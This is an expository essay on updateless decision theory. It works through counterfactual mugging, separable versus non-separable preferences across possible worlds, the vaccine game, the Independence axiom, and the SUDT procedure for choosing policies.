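# How updateless decision theory treats coexisting and mutually exclusive possible worlds

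## Possible worlds, updating and the problem of the lost coin toss

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice under uncertainty. An agent that follows it chooses a plan that specifies an action for everything it might observe, and judges the plan by how well it does across all the worlds the agent considered possible at the outset. The agent then follows the plan whatever it observes. Wei Dai proposed the theory in 2009 on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and artificial intelligence, where much of the later work on it has also appeared.

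The more usual procedure is to observe first, rule out the possibilities that conflict with the observation, and then choose the best action given those that remain. In everyday decisions, both procedures lead to the same action. They differ in a family of odd problems where a possibility the agent has already ruled out still seems relevant to what it should do. In the standard example, the agent has already lost a coin toss.

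### Worlds, weights and policies

A possible world is one complete way things might go, including everything the agent does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Possible Worlds* introduces the idea through larger and larger situations. Anne is at her desk, the desk is in a house, the house is in a city, and so on out to a situation that contains all the others, which is the actual world. Things could have gone otherwise in countless ways, and each complete way is another possible world. Nobody facing a decision writes down a whole world, so a short description of the parts that matter to the choice has to stand in for it.

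The encyclopedia's entry on expected utility, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, considers a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. She puts the chance of rain at 0.6. Her utilities, which measure how strongly she prefers each outcome, are 10 for staying dry with her hands free, 5 for staying dry with an umbrella, and 0 for getting wet. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities it might lead to, each weighted by its probability. Taking the umbrella gives 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it gives 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. The decision depends on the sizes of the gaps between the utilities as well as their order. If the utilities were 8, 4 and 2, she would rank the outcomes the same way, but leaving the umbrella would have the higher expected utility, 4.4 compared with 4.

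The weights 0.6 and 0.4 belong to her prior, which is how she weights worlds before she takes any observation into account. Suppose she can look at the sky before setting out, and her more detailed prior is 0.5 for a dark sky and then rain, 0.1 for a dark sky and no rain, 0.1 for a clear sky and then rain, and 0.3 for a clear sky and no rain. Updating means dropping the worlds that conflict with the observation and rescaling the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. If she sees a clear sky, she drops the dark-sky worlds, and the remaining weights of 0.1 and 0.3 become 0.25 and 0.75. Leaving the umbrella at home now has an expected utility of 7.5, against 5 for taking it. If the sky had been dark, she would have updated in the same way, and taking it would have had the higher expected utility.

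She could also settle the matter before looking. A policy is a rule giving an action for every observation the agent might make. With two skies and two actions there are four policies, and she can score each of them with the original weights:

| Policy | Expected utility under the prior |
|---|---|
| Always take the umbrella | 5 |
| Always leave it | 4 |
| Take it if the sky is dark, leave it if clear | 6 |
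| Take it if the sky is clear, leave it if dark | 3 |

The best policy is to do what she would have done by updating. This is because a policy's score is the sum of two parts, one for the dark-sky worlds and one for the clear-sky worlds, and what she does under a clear sky affects only the clear-sky part. That part is 3 if she leaves the umbrella and 2 if she takes it. Updating divides both numbers by 0.4, the total weight of the clear-sky worlds, which gives 7.5 and 5. Leaving the umbrella still scores higher, because dividing two numbers by the same positive amount never changes which is larger.

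An updateless agent can act on what it sees, though the name leads some people to think otherwise. The walker's best policy, for example, depends on the sky. The agent is updateless because it chooses its policy from the standpoint of its prior. *The entangled dimensions of decision theory* (2026), a post that sorts decision theories along several axes, distinguishes updateless agents from updateful and resolute ones. An updateful agent solves its problem afresh at each decision point, using whatever it has learned. A resolute agent also updates its beliefs, but carries out a plan it adopted earlier even if it would now prefer something else. Resolute and updateless agents may act alike in a given case, but for different reasons.

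### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) presents a problem in which choosing the best policy in advance and choosing the best action after updating lead to different decisions. A predictor, which many of the sources call Omega, can forecast what people would do and never lies. It tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on tails. The agent first learns of the arrangement after the coin has landed tails, when the predictor asks for the money. Nesov adds that nothing else depends on the answer and that the two will never meet again, so the agent cannot gain a useful reputation by paying.

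(Anyone who goes to the originals should know that several of them, Dai's founding post included, swap the faces of the coin and have the predictor ask for the money on heads. Nothing depends on this, and from here on the request always comes on tails.)

An updating agent treats tails as an observation like any other. It drops the worlds in which the coin landed heads and compares what is left, which is losing $100 or losing nothing. So it refuses. Yet the same agent, had someone described the arrangement to it before the toss, would have wanted to be an agent that pays, because by Nesov's sum such agents come out $4,950 ahead on average. (The sum treats a dollar as one unit of utility.)

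In the umbrella case, the two parts of the sum could be maximized separately, so the walker could ignore dark skies once she had seen a clear one. This fails in counterfactual mugging because the payment on heads depends on what the agent does on tails. An agent that ignores the heads worlds after seeing tails therefore leaves out one of the consequences of its own policy, and rescaling the remaining probabilities does not restore it.

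Nesov suggests that an agent with advance notice could get around this by signing a contract with a third party to forfeit $1,000 if it ever refuses to pay the predictor. Even an updating agent would then pay the $100, because refusing would cost more. But the agent in the problem had no notice, and Nesov asks whether giving up $100 for a purely counterfactual benefit can be "an example of winning", which was the forum's usual test of a rational choice.

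Comments under Nesov's post show this disagreement. One reader suggests imagining that the coin had landed heads and the predictor said it would have handed over $10,000, but that it had simulated the agent on tails and the agent refused to pay. The reader argues that anyone in that position would wish to have been the sort of person who pays. Since both results are equally likely, one should want to be that sort of person now, which means paying when tails comes up. The reader who had asked for an explanation objects that the two results are no longer equally likely, because the coin has landed.

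In *Coherent Care*, Abram Demski argues against the view that both readers are right because they are answering different questions, one about which policy is best and the other about which action is best. Demski attributes a view of this kind to the philosopher Daniel Herrmann. Demski proposes treating a decision problem as something one puts a decision procedure into. The procedure runs wherever the problem requires it, including inside the predictor's forecast, and is judged by the average utility it obtains. By that measure the procedure that pays is better, and there is only one question. This works if average utility over both results of the toss is the right measure, which the second reader would presumably deny. Another of Demski's arguments relies less on averages: an agent is a bundle of decisions that share a purpose, and good advice should not set some of those decisions against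 others. Demski also grants that UDT has a disadvantage here, because an updateless agent has to get a prior from somewhere, whereas updateful theories need only the agent's present beliefs.

### Where the theory came from

Nesov posted the problem in March 2009, though a commenter on the post traced a version of it to someone named Korff, whose ideas the philosopher Kenny Easwaran had reported in 2007. Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* followed in August 2009. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who also wrote on the forum, had been referring to an unpublished "timeless decision theory". Dai saw little hope of its appearing soon and set out to combine ideas from the forum's discussions with some new ones. The post's first worked example was counterfactual mugging, but Dai's later *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* gives anthropic reasoning as the original reason for thinking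 in an updateless direction. Anthropic reasoning deals with what people may infer from their own existence and position. It often involves indexical uncertainty, which means not knowing which person, copy or moment in a world one is. Dai's *List of Problems That Motivated UDT* (2012) includes puzzles about copied minds and about Sleeping Beauty, an experimental subject who wakes once or twice depending on a coin toss and cannot tell which waking is which.

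Dai's post describes the agent as a program, S. Its input is everything the agent remembers and perceives, and its output is a decision. A world is a larger program that may run S somewhere inside it. When S receives an input, it works out how each possible output would affect the worlds it cares about. Some of those worlds never give S that input and do not otherwise depend on its output. Their value is the same whatever S decides, so S can leave them out of the comparison. In ordinary cases this has the same effect as updating, but S never has to set a probability to zero and rescale the rest.

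In counterfactual mugging, S cannot leave out the heads world. Nobody asks the agent for money there, but the predictor works out what S would answer if somebody did. The agent's answer on tails and the predictor's forecast on heads therefore both depend on the output of the same computation. This link is a logical dependence, which needs no signal or cause passing between the worlds.

Dai soon revised the theory so that the agent chooses its whole policy in one go. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, put the revised version, UDT1.1, into symbols. For every policy f the agent computes

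EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E)

where E runs over the ways in which the worlds might unfold, M(f, E) is the probability the agent gives to E on the supposition that it follows f, and U(E) is the utility of E. It finds the policy with the highest total, and when an observation comes in it looks up the action which that policy prescribes. The observation appears nowhere in the sum.

### Two questions about the heads world

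The updateless agent pays $100 because of a world it knows is not its own, which raises the question of whether the heads world still counts or is only an alternative that did not happen. In *Another attempt to explain UDT*, cousin_it (2010) describes the agent as not noticing that it "is" in the tails world. On this account, there are two worlds whose weights never change, and the agent adds up the consequences of its decision in both. A commenter on *SUDT*, a post that presents a simplified version of the theory, objects that such an agent cannot give special preference to what happens in the world it knows it occupies.

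Discussions of the point often run together a question about what exists and a question about how to set up a decision problem.

The metaphysical question is whether other possible worlds are real. The philosopher David Lewis held that they are as real as this one and made of the same sort of stuff. On Lewis's account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, "actual" works like "here", in that each speaker uses it for the world they inhabit. Nothing in one world has any causal effect in another. Lewis's opponents, the abstractionists, take a possible world to be a total way things could be, something like a complete description. All these descriptions exist, but only one of them obtains.

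The question is whether an agent should model the possible worlds as mutually exclusive or coexisting when it makes a decision. In an exclusive model, the worlds are alternatives in one probability space. Exactly one is actual, and the agent scores each separately. The textbook theory uses this model, and the encyclopedia's account of expected utility assumes that exactly one state of the world obtains, the agent performs exactly one act, and exactly one outcome follows. In a coexisting model, all the worlds count together, and the agent has preferences over the combination of what happens in each. Dai's founding post allows both. Dai notes that if an agent's preferences about one world don't depend on what happens in another, a probability for each world and a utility function for each world's history are enough to represent them. In general, representing an agent's preferences requires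 a single utility function over the whole list of histories, U(E1, E2, E3, …).

Answering the metaphysical question does not settle the modelling question. Someone could agree with Lewis that all possible worlds are real and still use an exclusive model, because they may not know which one they live in, and only one answer is right. For example, two of the interpretations of probability in Dai's *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009) assume that all possible worlds are real. On one, the weights express the agent's beliefs about which world it is in, and on the other, they express how much it cares about each world.

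A coexisting model doesn't require belief in other worlds either. In *Counterfactual Desirability*, Bradley and Stefánsson observe that an outcome's desirability often depends on what could have happened instead. For example, ending up with nothing may be worse for someone who turned down a sure prize than for someone who never had the chance of one. They extend a standard decision theory to represent such preferences, which connect what happens in one possible world with what happens in others. A person can have these preferences while being certain that the other worlds are only ways things might have gone.

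Nesov added a postscript to the original problem to keep metaphysics from deciding it. Some physicists accept the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible result of a quantum event occurs in some branch of reality. (In the terms used above, all those branches together make up one possible world.) A reader who accepts this interpretation might pay because somebody in another branch really does receive $10,000. Nesov therefore specifies in the postscript that the coin is deterministic and lands the same way in the overwhelming majority of branches, so the predictor considers paying out in almost none of them. If the agent should still pay, the reason cannot be that the heads world exists. Dai similarly suggests that an agent may simply have preferences about mathematical structures, in which case its decisions can take those structures into account even if they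 do not exist physically.

The case for paying does not depend on a coexisting model either. Nesov's figure of $4,950 is an ordinary weighted average over two exclusive alternatives, each scored by itself. The agent gets it by not updating, which it can do under either model. However, an exclusive model cannot express a concern with how the worlds compare. For example, an agent might want the heads world and the tails world to turn out equally well, and would then dislike a policy that leaves it $10,000 richer in one and $100 poorer in the other. No choice of weights and separate scores can capture that preference, because it is about the two worlds together.

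## Deciding whether the worlds can be scored separately

Most agents in the literature can score each world separately, but an agent that wants the heads world and the tails world to turn out equally well can't. It helps to find out early which kind of agent a problem involves, because scoring the worlds separately makes the problem much smaller but gives wrong answers for the second kind.

### Two forms of utility

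The general form of utility in *Towards a New Decision Theory* is a single function over the histories of all the worlds:

U(E1, E2, E3, …)

The special form is a weighted sum:

p1·u(E1) + p2·u(E2) + p3·u(E3) + …

Here p1 is the weight of the first world and u(E1) is the utility of its history taken alone. The special form applies only if the agent's preferences are separable, meaning that the value of what happens in one world doesn't depend on what happens in another.

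The general form requires more knowledge than the weighted sum. Dai's agent often can't work out exactly how a world would unfold if it made a given choice, so for each possible choice it forms a probability distribution over lists of histories, then picks the choice with the highest expected utility. With the weighted sum, it can calculate expected utility one world at a time, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. It therefore needs only the probabilities of the histories within each world, not how histories in different worlds are correlated.

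Suppose some choice gives each of two worlds an even chance of turning out well. An agent with separable preferences can value the choice from these probabilities alone. An agent that is satisfied if at least one world turns out well also needs to know how the outcomes are correlated. Its chance of success is 1/2 if the worlds always turn out well or badly together, but it is certain to succeed if exactly one of them always turns out well.

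Nesov described a small version of the same choice in a comment under Dai's *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* (2009). Two choosers have three options each. One model treats each of the 3 × 3 = 9 joint decisions as a state and lets the agent's preferences give each state any value. The other model has six states, one for each option of each chooser. A joint decision is then a pair of states, one for each chooser, and its value is the sum of the two states' values.

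An agent can express fewer preferences with six states than with nine. The nine-state model has nine numbers to set. The six-state model has six, of which only five are independent, because adding a constant to one chooser's three numbers and subtracting it from the other's changes no total. Suppose the agent wants the two choosers to pick different options, and values a mismatch at 1 and a match at 0. Let x1, x2 and x3 be the contributions of the first chooser's options, and y1, y2 and y3 those of the second's. Matches are worth 0, so x1 + y1 = 0 and x2 + y2 = 0, and these four numbers add up to 0. Mismatches are worth 1, so x1 + y2 = 1 and x2 + y1 = 1, and the same four numbers add up to 2. This is a contradiction, so the six-state model can't represent the agent's preference.

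One advantage of the six-state model is that it defines "the probability of being the first chooser" as the total weight of that chooser's three states. In the nine-state model every state involves both choosers, and Nesov finds it unclear what such a probability could mean. The side-by-side arrangement seems right to Nesov for possible worlds that never interact, but Nesov adds that their independence "isn't really true, it's approximation".

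### A test for two worlds

The contradiction in the matching example leads to a general test. Let a and a′ be any two histories of one world, and b and b′ any two histories of the other. The preferences are separable if, for every such choice,

U(a, b) + U(a′, b′) = U(a, b′) + U(a′, b)

Rearranging gives U(a, b) − U(a′, b) = U(a, b′) − U(a′, b′). The gain from having a rather than a′ in one world is the same whether the other world has b or b′. If this always holds, then for any fixed pair of histories a0 and b0, U(a, b) = U(a, b0) + U(a0, b) − U(a0, b0). Utility is then the sum of a term that depends only on the first world, a term that depends only on the second, and a constant.

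Each side can be treated as a gamble. In the first gamble, an extra coin toss decides between the pair (a, b) and the pair (a′, b′). In the second, it decides between (a, b′) and (a′, b). Both gambles give the first world an even chance of a or a′, and the second world an even chance of b or b′. They differ only in how the histories are paired. An agent with separable preferences is indifferent between the two gambles, while an agent that wants the worlds to be equally good isn't.

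The test uses the sizes of the utilities because, for two worlds, a ranking alone is not enough. Suppose an agent can get 1 or 2 units of something in each world, and its utility is the product of the two amounts. It prefers 2 units to 1 in either world, whatever the other world contains, so its ranking looks independent. But U(1, 1) + U(2, 2) = 5, while U(1, 2) + U(2, 1) = 4. Replacing each utility with its logarithm would make the two sums equal without changing the ranking of the pairs. The test therefore needs utilities whose sizes are meaningful, as they are when the agent also has preferences among gambles over the pairs.

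With three or more worlds, a ranking can be enough to decide whether they can be scored separately. The required condition is that a preference between two lists never depends on the entries they share. For example, someone who prefers (3, 1, 5, 7) to (4, 1, 6, 7) must also prefer (3, 2, 5, 8) to (4, 2, 6, 8), where only the shared entries have changed. *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences* (Fishburn and Wakker, 1995) traces the history of this condition. Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that, given some continuity assumptions, preferences meet it exactly when they can be represented by a sum of separate functions, one for each place in the list. With only two places, lists that share an entry differ in just one place, so the condition is too weak to guarantee a sum.

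A sum of separate functions is not necessarily expected utility, as Fishburn and Wakker point out. It is expected utility only if each world's function is the same utility function multiplied by that world's probability. An agent that cares only about money in one world and only about music in another passes the test for separability, but no single utility function u describes what it wants in both.

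Economists applied the condition to baskets of goods before anyone applied it to uncertain events, and it often fails for goods. The value of a left shoe depends on how many right shoes one has, and apples may be worth less to someone who has plenty of pears. The condition on baskets is mathematically the same as the sure-thing principle, which the statistician Leonard Savage put forward for choices under uncertainty. In Savage's example, a businessman would buy a property if the Republican candidate won the next election and would also buy it if the Democrat won, so he should buy it even though he doesn't know who will win.

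The condition is more convincing for elections than for shoes because only one candidate will win. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose book founded the modern theory of expected utility, wrote that the alternatives in a gamble are "mutually exclusive, so that no possibility of complementarity and the like exists". Paul Samuelson had doubts about the condition until 1950, when, by his own account, much brooding over the words "mutually-exclusive" removed them. Someone who uses a coexisting model can't use this defence, because the worlds in that model are like goods in one basket, and whether their values add up depends on what the agent wants.

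### The vaccine game

*indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* gives an example where separate scores can't simply be added, although it involves two places in one world rather than two worlds. Someone copies the agent while it sleeps. The original and the copy wake in identical rooms, each with three buttons. Button A gives whoever presses it vaccine A, and button B gives them vaccine B. Button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the copy. The goal is for at least one of them to get an effective vaccine, and Dai's answer is to press C.

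To put numbers on this, assume that exactly one of the vaccines works and that the odds on which one are even. The original and the copy think alike and see the same thing, so they press the same button. If they press A, both get vaccine A and the chance of success is 1/2. Button B is no better. If they press C, one of them gets the vaccine that works, whichever it is, and success is certain. The chance of success for each combination is:

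| | Copy gets A | Copy gets B |
|---|---|---|
| Original gets A | 1/2 | 1 |
| Original gets B | 1 | 1/2 |

The two entries for matching vaccines add up to 1, and the two for different vaccines add up to 2, so the preferences fail the test.

This result depends on what the agent values, not on the copying of people. Using one of each vaccine protects exactly one person, and using the same vaccine twice protects both people or neither, with equal probability. If the agent wanted to protect as many of the two as possible and valued each at 1, every entry in the table would be 1, so the test would come out equal and the agent wouldn't care which button it pressed. If it needed both to survive, the matching entries would be 1/2 and the others 0, so the test would fail in the other direction and C would be the worst button.

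Dai explains why the usual expected utility method doesn't work here. To use it, the agent would have to say what each button leads to in each room. If it describes only what happens in that room, as in "immunizes me with vaccine A", it can't give the result a utility, because a dose of A is worth more when the other person has had B. If it describes what happens in both rooms, the result is the same whichever room it is in, so the probability of being in one room or the other doesn't affect the decision.

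### The same vaccines in two coin worlds

The example also works with two possible worlds instead of two rooms. There is now one person and no copying. A fair coin lands heads or tails, the person sees which, and then takes vaccine A or vaccine B. Exactly one vaccine works, and it is the same one in both worlds. A policy specifies which vaccine to take on heads and which on tails.

In an exclusive model, only one of the two worlds is actual, so there is only one person to protect. Suppose the policy is to take A on heads and B on tails. The person survives if the coin lands heads and A works, or if it lands tails and B works. Each of these has a chance of 1/4, so the person's chance of surviving is 1/2. The other three policies also give 1/2. A biased coin would not change this, because the person's chance is 1/2 whichever way it lands.

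Suppose the two worlds coexist and protecting one of them is enough. Taking different vaccines in the two worlds is now certain to succeed, while taking the same vaccine in both has a 50% chance of success.

At even odds, the agent with the exclusive model is indifferent, so it could follow the other agent's policy at no cost. If vaccine A is a little more likely to work, the two agents disagree outright:

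| Policy | Exclusive, even odds | One protected world is enough, even odds | Exclusive, A works with chance 0.6 | One protected world is enough, A works with chance 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A in both worlds | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B in both worlds | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| A on heads, B on tails | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| B on heads, A on tails | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

With the exclusive model, the agent should take vaccine A however the coin lands. Letting the coin decide which vaccine to take would only lower the chance that the actual person survives, and someone who took the wrong vaccine isn't helped by the fact that they would have taken the right one had the coin landed the other way. With the coexisting model and this goal, the agent should let the coin decide, so that copies in different worlds take different vaccines.

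The disagreement arises only if the agent with the coexisting model also has a goal, such as "at least one", that can't be split into a part for each world. An agent that believes both worlds count might instead add up the protected people in each, weighted equally. Its preferences would then be separable, and it would choose as the agent with the exclusive model does.

### Dai's argument about Independence

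Dai's post uses the vaccine game to support a broader claim about the Independence axiom. Under this axiom, an agent that prefers A to B also prefers a gamble that gives A with some probability and C otherwise to one that gives B with the same probability and C otherwise. Dai finds the axiom plausible when the probabilities concern which possible world is actual, because a preference about what happens in one world shouldn't depend on what happens in the others. Dai asks, "Why should it, if only one possible world is actual?"

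Under indexical uncertainty, all the places where the agent might be exist together, and what happens in one can affect another. In the vaccine game, the effect comes through the agent's preferences. The axiom requires that giving the original A instead of B be an improvement when the copy gets A if and only if it is an improvement when the copy gets B, but it is an improvement only when the copy gets B.

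Places can also affect each other physically, as in one commenter's example. A room has two buttons. Button X pays $100 with probability p on each press. Button Y pays $150 with the same probability, but it can pay only once. The agent visits the room twice and loses its memory in between, so it can't tell the visits apart. Unless it can randomize, it has to press the same button both times.

Pressing X earns 2p × $100 on average. Pressing Y earns $150 multiplied by the chance of at least one success, which is 2p − p². Y earns more when p is below 2/3, and X earns more when p is above it. At p = 0.9, X earns $180 and Y earns $148.50. An agent that considered one visit by itself would always press Y, because $150 beats $100 at the same odds. Even though the agent only wants to maximize its total dollars over the two visits, it can't score them separately, because a success with Y on the first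 visit leaves nothing to win on the second.

Several readers of *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* couldn't see a puzzle. cousin_it retold the vaccine game as an experiment with two people in separate rooms, who each have buttons marked "1", "2" and "my room number". They win $100 each if they press buttons for different numbers. Both should obviously press "my room number", and cousin_it asked what was so interesting about the problem.

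Dai replied that the puzzle had disappeared because game theory already takes account of how the players' choices interact. The solution to cousin_it's game never uses the probability of being in room 1, which made Dai wonder whether such probabilities mean anything. Dai and cousin_it disagree less than they seem to. In cousin_it's version, the prize depends on the pair of buttons pressed, so the retelling in effect uses a utility over combinations. It removes the puzzle by giving up the attempt to value each room alone.

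Another commenter proposed treating each place the agent might be as a different state of the world, and computing a utility for each. This works if the utility covers everything that happens in both rooms. But the two states then have the same utility, so the probabilities again make no difference, as Dai had said.

In 2024, a reader questioned whether the vaccine game violates the Independence axiom, and Dai largely agreed that it might not. Pressing C gives A to the original and B to the copy, and the two possible results differ only in which of them the agent is. One of the other buttons gives both of them A, and the other gives both of them B. Pressing C isn't a gamble between those two results, so an agent can prefer it to both other buttons without violating the axiom.

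Dai thought the original post had assumed causal decision theory, in which an agent considers only what its act causes, not what the act indicates about a copy's choice. On that assumption, C looks like an even chance of A or B, and preferring it to both violates Independence. Dai now saw the vaccine game as more of an argument against causal decision theory than against Independence, but thought the point about physical interaction might still hold.

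This seems right, and it fits the general form of utility in Dai's August 2009 post. An agent that uses U(E1, E2, …) still maximizes expected utility, though Dai called this a placeholder until someone worked out how to deal with mathematical uncertainty. The agent has preferences among gambles over whole lists of histories. These preferences obey the Independence axiom, but they need not be separable between the worlds within a list.

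*On The Independence Axiom* (2026), a post that argues for abandoning the axiom, discusses Benja Fallenstein's 2012 defence of it. Fallenstein imagines a perfect reasoner who chooses once among complete plans. Each plan leads to a probability distribution over outcomes, and an outcome includes everything the reasoner cares about. The post grants that the axiom is "very nearly trivially true" in this setting. But if the reasoner cares about what happens in several worlds at once, each outcome is a list of histories, and the argument gives no reason to score those worlds separately.

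### Describing the worlds before applying the test

Anyone can keep separate scores by changing what counts as part of a world. In the coin version of the vaccine problem, the history of the heads world could include "takes A, and would have taken B on tails". The agent can give that history a high utility and then average over heads and tails as usual. *On The Independence Axiom* objects to a similar defense of the axiom. Suppose someone refuses a gamble because losing would mean having passed up a sure million. They could say that "nothing, after missing a sure million" and "nothing" are different outcomes. But if every such difference counts, no pattern of choices could violate the axiom.

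The objection also applies to the test for separability. The test is trivial unless each world's description covers only what happens in that world. With such descriptions, the preferences Bradley and Stefánsson study, in which an outcome is worse because of what could have happened instead, will generally fail the test. An agent can still include the other worlds in each description if that makes the calculation easier, but it then has to know the whole policy before it can score any one world, so scoring them separately saves no work.

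Whether the worlds can be scored separately also depends on which worlds are listed. Schipper (2016) shows this in *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty* with a puzzle by Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are green or blue in unknown proportions. Many people would rather win $100 if a ball drawn from the urn is red than if it is green, but would rather bet on "green or blue" than on "red or blue". The two bets in each pair pay the same if the ball is blue, so by the sure-thing principle that case should not affect the choice between them. Someone who prefers red to green should then also prefer "red or blue" to "green or blue".

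Schipper supposes that the person very slightly suspects that the experimenter's description is wrong and that there may be one brown ball, which would pay on the two popular bets but not on the other two. With 30 balls of each ordinary colour and the one brown ball, the bet on red is worth about $34 and the bet on green $33, while "green or blue" is worth $67 and "red or blue" $66. The popular choices then maximize ordinary expected utility. So preferences that look inseparable over three possibilities can be separable over four, and someone who seems to fail the test may only be considering a possibility that the modeller left out.

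### Four links between worlds

Separability concerns only what the agent wants. Worlds can be linked in other ways, and people sometimes take one link for another, so it is worth checking a problem for each of these:

1. Consequences. Does what the agent does in one world change what happens in another? A predictor can create this link between possible worlds, and the button that pays only once creates it between two visits to a room. The agent then can't choose its actions one at a time, but it may still be able to score each world separately and add up the results.

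2. Preferences. Does the value of what happens in one world depend on what happens in another? This is the link that the test detects. If it is there, no weights and separate utilities will represent what the agent wants, and it needs a utility over combinations.

3. A shared constraint. Does the agent make the same observation in both worlds? If so, its policy has to give the same action in both. The walker with the umbrella can't take it in the clear-sky worlds where it rains and leave it in the clear-sky worlds where it stays dry. In the vaccine game, this is why button C is so useful. Without it, the original and the copy could do no better than 1/2 by pressing the same button. If each tossed a coin to choose between A and B, they would get different vaccines half the time, and their chance of success would rise to 3/4. Nesov treats indexical uncertainty as nothing more than this constraint: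 the agent must act alike in situations it can't tell apart.

4. Agreements. Could agents in different worlds each do better by serving the other's aims as well as their own? Nesov thinks they could, and for that reason regards Independence as an approximation even between worlds of which only one is actual.

Counterfactual mugging has the first link without the second, which is why Nesov could reach the figure of $4,950 by scoring each world separately.

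The lack of the second link is easier to see with all the combinations written out, including those that no policy can bring about. Each entry is the average gain or loss in dollars:

| | Keeps the $100 on tails | Pays the $100 on tails |
|---|---|---|
| Receives $10,000 on heads | 5,000 (out of reach) | 4,950 (the agent pays) |
| Receives nothing on heads | 0 (the agent refuses) | −50 (out of reach) |

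These preferences pass the test, because 5,000 − 50 = 4,950 + 0. Losing $100 on tails costs the agent $50 on average whether or not it receives $10,000 on heads. The predictor makes two of the combinations unreachable but doesn't change what any of them is worth to the agent. An agent that considered only the tails world would think that refusing to pay moved it from right to left in the table, for a gain of 50. It is actually choosing between the top right, worth 4,950, and the bottom left, worth 0.

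Nor does the predictor spoil the exclusive model, even though textbook theories don't allow the agent's actions to affect which state of the world is actual. Schipper quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow, who defined a state as a description that would tell anyone who knew it to be true what every action would lead to. "The coin lands heads and the predictor pays" isn't a suitable state here, because the agent's policy affects it. "The coin lands heads, and the predictor pays agents who would pay on tails" is suitable. It is fixed whatever the agent does, and it gives a consequence for every policy. (A state in this sense covers several possible worlds, one for each policy the agent might follow.)

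*On The Independence Axiom* treats the two links as one. It quotes a 2022 comment by Scott Garrabrant, who wrote that every known argument for utility assumes or implies that an agent stops caring about the worlds its observations rule out. Updateless agents keep caring about those worlds. The post infers that they violate Independence, since they judge a whole policy at once and the value of what they do on heads depends on what they do on tails. In counterfactual mugging, the value does depend on this, but only through the predictor. The agent that pays is comparing two ordinary gambles by their averages, as the axiom allows, and differs from an agent that refuses only in not repeating the comparison after the coin has landed. If Garrabrant is right, the usual arguments against non-separable preferences don't apply to an updateless agent, so it is free to have them, but updatelessness doesn't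 require it to.

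## Choosing one policy for all the worlds

Once an agent has listed the worlds and decided how to value what happens in them, it has to find the best policy. Benja Fallenstein's simple updateless decision theory (SUDT) is a toy version of UDT for doing this with pencil and paper. It leaves out Dai's programs and the reasoning about their outputs, and keeps only what the agent needs to compare policies.

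### The steps

1. List the possible worlds and give each a prior probability.
2. List the situations in which the agent might have to choose, each given by what it remembers and perceives.
3. For each situation, list the available actions.
4. Form the policies. Each policy picks one action for every situation on the list.
5. Write down the outcome function o(w, π), which gives the outcome in world w if the agent follows policy π.
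6. Give each outcome a utility, u.
7. Choose the policy with the highest expected utility under the prior:

EU(π) = Σ P(w) · u(o(w, π))

The sum runs over all the worlds. SUDT's worlds do not specify what the agent does, because the policy determines that, so these worlds are states in Arrow's sense. "The heads world" here means the state in which the coin lands heads.

The outcome function takes a whole policy as input, although in everyday problems the actions the agent takes in w would be enough. The outcome in one world can therefore depend on what the agent would do after an observation it never makes there. In an exclusive model, for example, a choice on tails can affect what happens on heads, even though only one of the two worlds is actual.

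*UDT1.01*, a 2024 post about turning UDT into a usable algorithm, sets up its environments the same way. A function takes the agent's policy and the history so far, and returns a probability for each possible next observation. The post uses "acausal" for a decision's effects on timelines the agent isn't in, and "retrocausal" for its effects on the agent's own past through a prediction.

A policy can affect whether a situation arises. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, imagine an AI that trades on the stock market and a researcher who can predict its behaviour perfectly. The researcher has a virus that, once released, will cost each of them at least $150 million unless the AI pays the researcher $100 million. The researcher will release it only if quite sure that the AI will pay. Once the virus is out, paying is cheaper than refusing. But a policy of paying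 loses $100 million, while a policy of refusing loses nothing, because the researcher predicts that the AI would refuse and so never releases the virus, which means the AI never actually has to refuse.

SUDT takes the outcome function as given. A full version of UDT has to work out what would follow if its own algorithm had a different output, and Soares and Fallenstein knew of no fully satisfactory formal account of how to do that.

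### Counterfactual mugging with $100 to start

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai writes counterfactual mugging as a short program in which the agent starts with $100. The outcomes are then final balances. The agent has to choose in only one situation, when the predictor asks for money on tails, so there are just two policies:

| | Heads (0.5) | Tails (0.5) | Expected balance |
|---|---|---|---|
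| Pay if asked | $10,100 | $0 | $5,050 |
| Refuse if asked | $100 | $100 | $100 |

Paying gives 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10,100 = $5,050. The difference between the policies is $4,950, the same as in Nesov's sum, because the starting balance adds $100 to both.

The predictor doesn't have to be perfect. Dai requires only that paying make a forecast of payment more likely "by a sufficiently large margin", and the table can be extended to show how large. Suppose the predictor is right with probability q, whichever policy the agent follows. On heads, an agent that would pay gets the $10,000 with probability q, and an agent that would refuse gets it by mistake with probability 1 − q. The expected balances are:

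Pay: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (100 + 10,000q) = 50 + 5,000q

Refuse: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (100 + 10,000(1 − q)) = 5,100 − 5,000q

Paying is better if 10,000q > 5,050, so q must be above 0.505. A predictor only slightly better than a coin toss is enough, because the prize is a hundred times the payment. In general, for a payment c and a prize b, the threshold is 1/2 + c/(2b). *UDT1.01* uses $10 and $100, which raises the threshold to 0.55, but the post also assumes a predictor that is right more than a thousand times for every mistake.

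These thresholds assume that the predictor is equally reliable about both kinds of agent. Without that assumption, paying is the better policy if it raises the chance of getting the prize on heads by more than one percentage point. If a predictor forecasts payment for everyone, it is always right about agents that pay, but nobody has a reason to pay.

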